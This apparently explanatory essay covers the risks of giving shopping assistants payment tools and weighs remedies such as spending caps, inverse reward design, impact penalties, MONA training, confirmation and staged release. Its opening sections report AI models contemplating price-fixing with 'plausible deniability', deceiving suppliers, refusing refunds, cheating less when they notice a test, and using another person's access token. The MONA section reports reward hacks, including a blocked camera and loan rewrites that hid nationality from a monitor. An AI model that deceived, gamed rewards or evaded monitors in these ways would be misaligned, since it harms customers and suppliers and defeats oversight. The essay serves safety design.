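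Models sometimes refuse unethical ways to make money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 5.5 also rejected it repeatedly. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Presumably none of these models had been trained specifically on how to behave when running a simulated vending machine.

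But the models often recognized that a norm applied and then failed to act on that judgement. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and then moved towards similar arrangements.

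The models also applied norms unevenly. Opus 5.5 would not collude with rivals, but it deceived suppliers and refused refunds, which are about as easy to recognize as wrong. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it did. Opus 4.8's refusals seemed to come from fear of consequences rather than ethics. In one case, it declined to collude because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. A model with that motive might behave quite differently with a tool that leaves no record.

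Good conduct is harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that offered an easy way to cheat, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. So Fable 5.2 could usually tell what its testers would disapprove of and avoid it, but it often cheated without the reminder. This was quick, tentative work on a single task. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, so newer models may well be improving, but some of the improvement could depend on their noticing the test.

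Companies' own audits face the same difficulty. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an audit of about 2,000 scenarios. Two days later, Andon Labs reported that the same model had lied to suppliers. These findings can both be true, since a model can improve on its predecessors and still lie. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 36% of the audit transcripts for Opus 5.5, and in 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said little about whether this made the models behave better or worse.

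Knowledge of norms therefore offers a protection that neither the shop's software nor a feed had, but it is unreliable. A company that adds a payment tool to an assistant can't infer from the assistant's good answers about fraud that it will pay people honestly. The company would learn more by giving the assistant the tool in a setting the assistant doesn't think is a test, and checking what happens to the people on the other side of the transaction.

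## Ways to add a tool without trusting the old objective

Suppose a shopping assistant has only recommended products. Its owner trained it to increase completed purchases, and it served customers well because they still had to decide to pay. The owner now wants to add a payment tool so the assistant can place orders itself. A completed purchase will then be weaker evidence of what the customer wanted, just as viewing time became weaker evidence of what viewers wanted once autoplay could start the next video.

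### Limiting what the assistant can choose

The simplest precaution is to restrict the optimizer's choices without changing its objective. Economists study this as delegation, in which a person lets a better-informed agent choose from a permitted set of options. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the model to Holmström's 1977 work. The model involves no pay, unlike Holmström and Milgrom's later model of which private activities a bank should allow.

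Suppose the right amount to spend on a printer, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100. The assistant can work out θ, but the customer can't. The customer's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and θ. If the customer lets the assistant choose the amount, it always overspends by b, so the loss is b². If the customer fixes the amount at $50 instead, the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

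Holmström proved that the best rule in this setting permits an unbroken range of choices, here everything up to a cap c. The best cap is the amount that is right on average in the cases where it binds. It binds when θ is above c − b, and the average of those values of θ is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to c gives

c = 1 − b.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same case to AI agents, where the cap represents a limit on spending, tool use or authority. Its formula gives an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3 at the best cap.

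| Overspending, b | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.0625 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

An assistant that overspends by $10 is far better than a fixed budget, and capping its spending adds little. If it overspends by $40 (b = 0.4), an uncapped assistant is nearly twice as bad as the fixed budget, but a capped one is still slightly better. The cap doesn't prevent overspending below it, so a customer who needs a $10 printer still gets a $50 one.

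Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the analysis beyond this case and found that a single range remains best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. If the agent's bias varies a lot with the circumstances, it may be best to let the agent choose between two fixed amounts.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows b for an AI system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticizes the classic models for assuming that the principal does. Bergemann and colleagues work out the best cap for an uncertain bias, as long as no possible bias exceeds the cap:

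c = 1 − √(mean bias² + variance of the bias).

If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the best cap is about $71. If the customer knew that b was 0.25, the average, the best cap would be $75, so uncertainty about b calls for a tighter cap. Asking the assistant how biased it is wouldn't help, because the more biased version would gain by claiming to be the less biased one. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* also finds that a single cap for all agents is best, provided the principal minds large errors sufficiently more than small ones.

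Ability tests may not help either. Their value depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased, and nobody knows which will be true of future assistants. If more capable systems are more biased, an owner would want to give high scorers a tighter cap, but a capable system could then score badly on purpose to get a looser one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing then does no better than giving every system the same cap. If more capable systems are less biased, testing works as well as knowing the bias, since a weak system can't fake a high score.

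Limits can also change what customers tell the assistant. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that if a limit changes what an automated agent does but leaves its best action within reach, users can gain by misreporting what they want. In one example, the best bid is 50% of the user's true value, but a rule caps bids at 40% of the value the user reports, so the user can get the best bid by reporting 1.25 times the true value. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers, and honest reports left some value unclaimed with every model. A shopper whose assistant spends at most 80% of the stated budget might learn to overstate it. A fixed dollar cap can avoid this, but only by ruling out some good purchases.

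Purchases vary in more ways than the model's single dimension can capture. A $60 cap doesn't prevent ten $60 purchases, or a $20 purchase of something useless. The theorems are sound, but they assume the owner knows which kind of excess to limit.

### Treating the old objective as evidence

Another method tries to detect what the old objective left out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the objective a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the setting they had in mind. The value of anything absent from that setting remains uncertain, even if the objective seems to score it precisely.

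In their model, an objective is a list of weights on features, such as time taken or grass crossed. Write w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, M for the old setting and w for one guess at the true weights. The probability of that guess is

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the guess's prior probability, and β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. The vector φ̃ lists the average amount of each feature that the system produces when it follows w̃ in the old setting, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if the guess is right. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective the designer could have written. A guess therefore becomes more probable if the designer's objective scores well under that guess compared with the alternatives.

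Their test used a simulated robot on a grid. The designer wanted it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and had in mind a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The researchers then put the robot on maps that were 5% lava. No behaviour on the old map involved lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the weight on lava has no effect on the formula. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the designer's objective and keeps its initial range of weights for it.

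The robot then picks the route with the highest worst-case score across the plausible weights. Suppose each ordinary square scores −1, and a lava square could score anything from −20 to +1. A short route over four ordinary squares and one lava square scores −24 at worst. A detour over eight ordinary squares scores −8, so the robot takes the detour. A robot that took the written objective literally, with a weight of zero on lava, would score the short route at −4 and drive through the lava.

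The cautious robot entered lava substantially less often than the literal one. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, because it headed for a target that both sensors agreed on. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the designer scored those measurements directly, but less well when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target.

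In a shopping assistant's old setting, the customer made every payment personally. Under this method, the assistant would treat the value of an unapproved payment as unknown and avoid making one, even if the customer would have welcomed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs a set of guesses that includes something close to the true objective, which is easier to arrange for four kinds of terrain than for everything people care about when they shop.

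The system can reduce the excess caution by asking its designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing an assistant to book flights. She adjusts its objective until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She forgets that she dislikes overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. The system can't learn this dislike from her finished objective, so it asks her to choose between two objectives, one that would select a $6 flight and another an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but when she chooses the second objective, the system learns that she minds flying overnight.

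In simulations, small sets of options beat the original method after as few as five questions, even when the system chose the questions at random. Carefully chosen questions did better still. The answers came from a mathematical model of a designer, so the simulations didn't test how well real people would handle such questions.

### Penalties for side effects and unfamiliar behaviour

An impact penalty is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to list. The system maximizes

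proxy − λ × impact,

where impact measures how much an action changes the world compared with doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, which keeps the things a proxy omits as they were.

Impact is hard to measure. Suppose the payment tool carries a penalty of one point for every $100 it spends. Paying $1,200 in rent then incurs a penalty of 12 points, while starting an unwanted $15 subscription incurs only 0.15, so the penalty mostly discourages the useful payment. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when rent is due. Some versions measure how much an action reduces the remaining options, which would make a non-refundable ticket more serious than a printer the customer can return. That seems better suited to payments, but somebody still has to decide which options count.

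Laidlaw and colleagues penalize a policy for departing from the reference policy, as measured by χ². This penalty would block the payment tool outright until someone supplies data on its use, just as it would block the shop's warranty.

That is a sensible default for a payment tool, and a small supervised trial can supply the data. Suppose the assistant makes a payment in 1% of conversations during the trial. Raising the share to 5% gives a χ² of only about 0.16, while paying in every conversation gives 99. The owner can expand the tool's use in small steps and collect new data after each one. But the data have to include how customers fared. If they cover only sales, the penalty will shrink as payments become more common in the data, whether or not the payments help anyone.

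### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) doubt that limits and penalties will be enough for very capable systems. A safe set of actions is hard to define because there are usually many ways to do something in the real world. The distance between a new policy and an old one also isn't directly related to how dangerous the new one is. Their alternative, developed at Google DeepMind, is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). It targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later reward.

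Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards, MONA uses an overseer's judgement:

score = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. Suppose pressing a customer to raise the spending limit earns 0 points now and 5 from later sales, while comparing two printers earns 1 point now and 2 later. Ordinary training favours pressing the customer by 5 to 3. If the overseer gives pressing the customer an approval of −1 and comparing the printers an approval of 2, MONA favours the comparison by 3 to −1.

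Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid.

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests that bad programs could pass | Programs that did better on hidden tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Rewrites that secretly signalled nationality | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
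| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | A blocked camera and two boxes in the hole | One box in the hole |

The loan test is the most worrying for anyone who relies on monitoring. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. The ordinary system avoided the penalty but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary system's performance fell sharply, while the MONA system's barely changed. In one example, the ordinary system described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

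In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from DeepMind's published data that, in a neural-network version of the box task, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time. Training with MONA led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time, but its approval came from an ideal overseer. Heath replaced that overseer with a trained model, as a company would probably have to, and the best such run produced no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. These pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so a lack of training may explain much of the shortfall.

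Approval also has to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model complete the loan task and used the outcome as approval, the hidden signals returned. A company with a payment tool would want to approve whatever led to sales that customers kept. It could use those sales results to decide whether to keep the tool, but using them to approve individual actions would undo the protection. Repeatedly choosing between trained versions by their later results might also undo it, as selection did in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

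MONA does not prevent bad actions that earn reward in a single step, such as recommending an overpriced printer with a convincing explanation. It can also reduce performance, because an overseer won't approve a good plan without seeing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised companies to improve their monitoring first. For a payment tool, MONA's most useful lesson for now may be to avoid rewarding the assistant for sales that result from permission the customer gave earlier.

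### Permissions and confirmation

A company can start with narrow permissions enforced outside the assistant. The payment service could issue a card number that works at one shop, for one order, up to $60, with a separate monthly limit to stop a run of small purchases. Telling the assistant to stay under $60 is weaker protection because the assistant may find a way around the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when it used another person's access token.

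Asking customers to confirm each order restores the decision that made their purchases good evidence. But it delays orders, and customers sometimes miss a bargain. Amazon's automatic buying partly avoids these problems by having the customer choose the product and the price in advance.

The usual objection to confirmation is that people approve without reading. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction in economics between formal and real authority. Someone can keep the right to sign off on decisions while real control passes to whoever selects the options and describes the trade-offs. The agent may also know about options that the person doesn't. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) identifies conditions under which an agent does best by leaving the principal unaware of relevant options.

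Asking customers to approve fewer purchases may protect them better. Suppose an assistant proposes 100 purchases a year, of which five are bad. If it asks about all 100 and the customer reads one request in ten, the customer will catch half a bad purchase a year on average. Now suppose it asks only about the 20 that are expensive or come from an unfamiliar seller, and these include four of the bad ones. A customer who reads three quarters of those requests will catch three bad purchases on average. The other 80 purchases then need other protection, such as easy refunds. A company could check whether customers read the requests by occasionally showing them a test order with an obvious mistake and cancelling it automatically.

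The confirmation page must also stay outside the assistant's control. If the assistant can redesign the page to increase completed purchases, it may find layouts like the aggressive one in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. A fixed page with the full price, any renewal and equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons would prevent this. The page could also show a cheaper alternative chosen by software separate from the assistant.

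### Releasing the tool in stages

| Stage | What the assistant can do | What to learn before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fill a basket that the customer pays for | Normal rates of returns and regretted purchases |
| 2 | Pay up to $60 once the customer confirms | Whether customers read the requests, and whether they return or regret more |
| 3 | Repeat earlier orders without asking, up to a monthly limit | Whether customers notice the charges and still want the goods months later |

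From the second stage, the company should offer the tool to a random group of customers and compare them with a random group who don't have it. The comparison has to include customers who ignore the offer, because customers who choose to use a payment tool may differ from the rest. Suppose 10% of customers without the tool regret a purchase in a given month, and 12% of customers with access to it do. Detecting that difference would take about 3,800 people in each group, by the formula used earlier for experiments on well-being. If only three in ten customers with access use the tool, the rise among users is nearly 7 percentage points, which the overall average would hide.

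Returns, disputed charges and survey answers about whether customers would buy the item again are better evidence than sales. YouTube builds predicted survey answers into its ranking, but a company testing a payment tool should keep at least some survey results out of training, or the trial could mislead the company, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o misled OpenAI. The company should also read a sample of the assistant's messages to sellers, since a customer survey leaves sellers out.

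Some effects take months to appear, so it is worth keeping a small comparison group without the tool after everyone else has it. If the tool is worth $2 a month to each customer, withholding it from 5% of a million customers for a year costs them $1.2 million in total. But if it leaves each customer $2 a month worse off, the other 950,000 lose $22.8 million a year, and without a comparison group the company might not find out.

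A company that has to decide this month can't wait for slow evidence, but it can act on early signs such as returns if it expands only the powers whose effects it can reverse. It can check later whether those signs predicted how customers felt after six months, and refunds need to stay available for at least that long. Subscriptions need extra care, because customers who haven't noticed a charge won't complain about it or mention it in a survey. The company could send each customer a list of the subscriptions their assistant has started, and cancel any that the customer has neither used nor chosen to keep.
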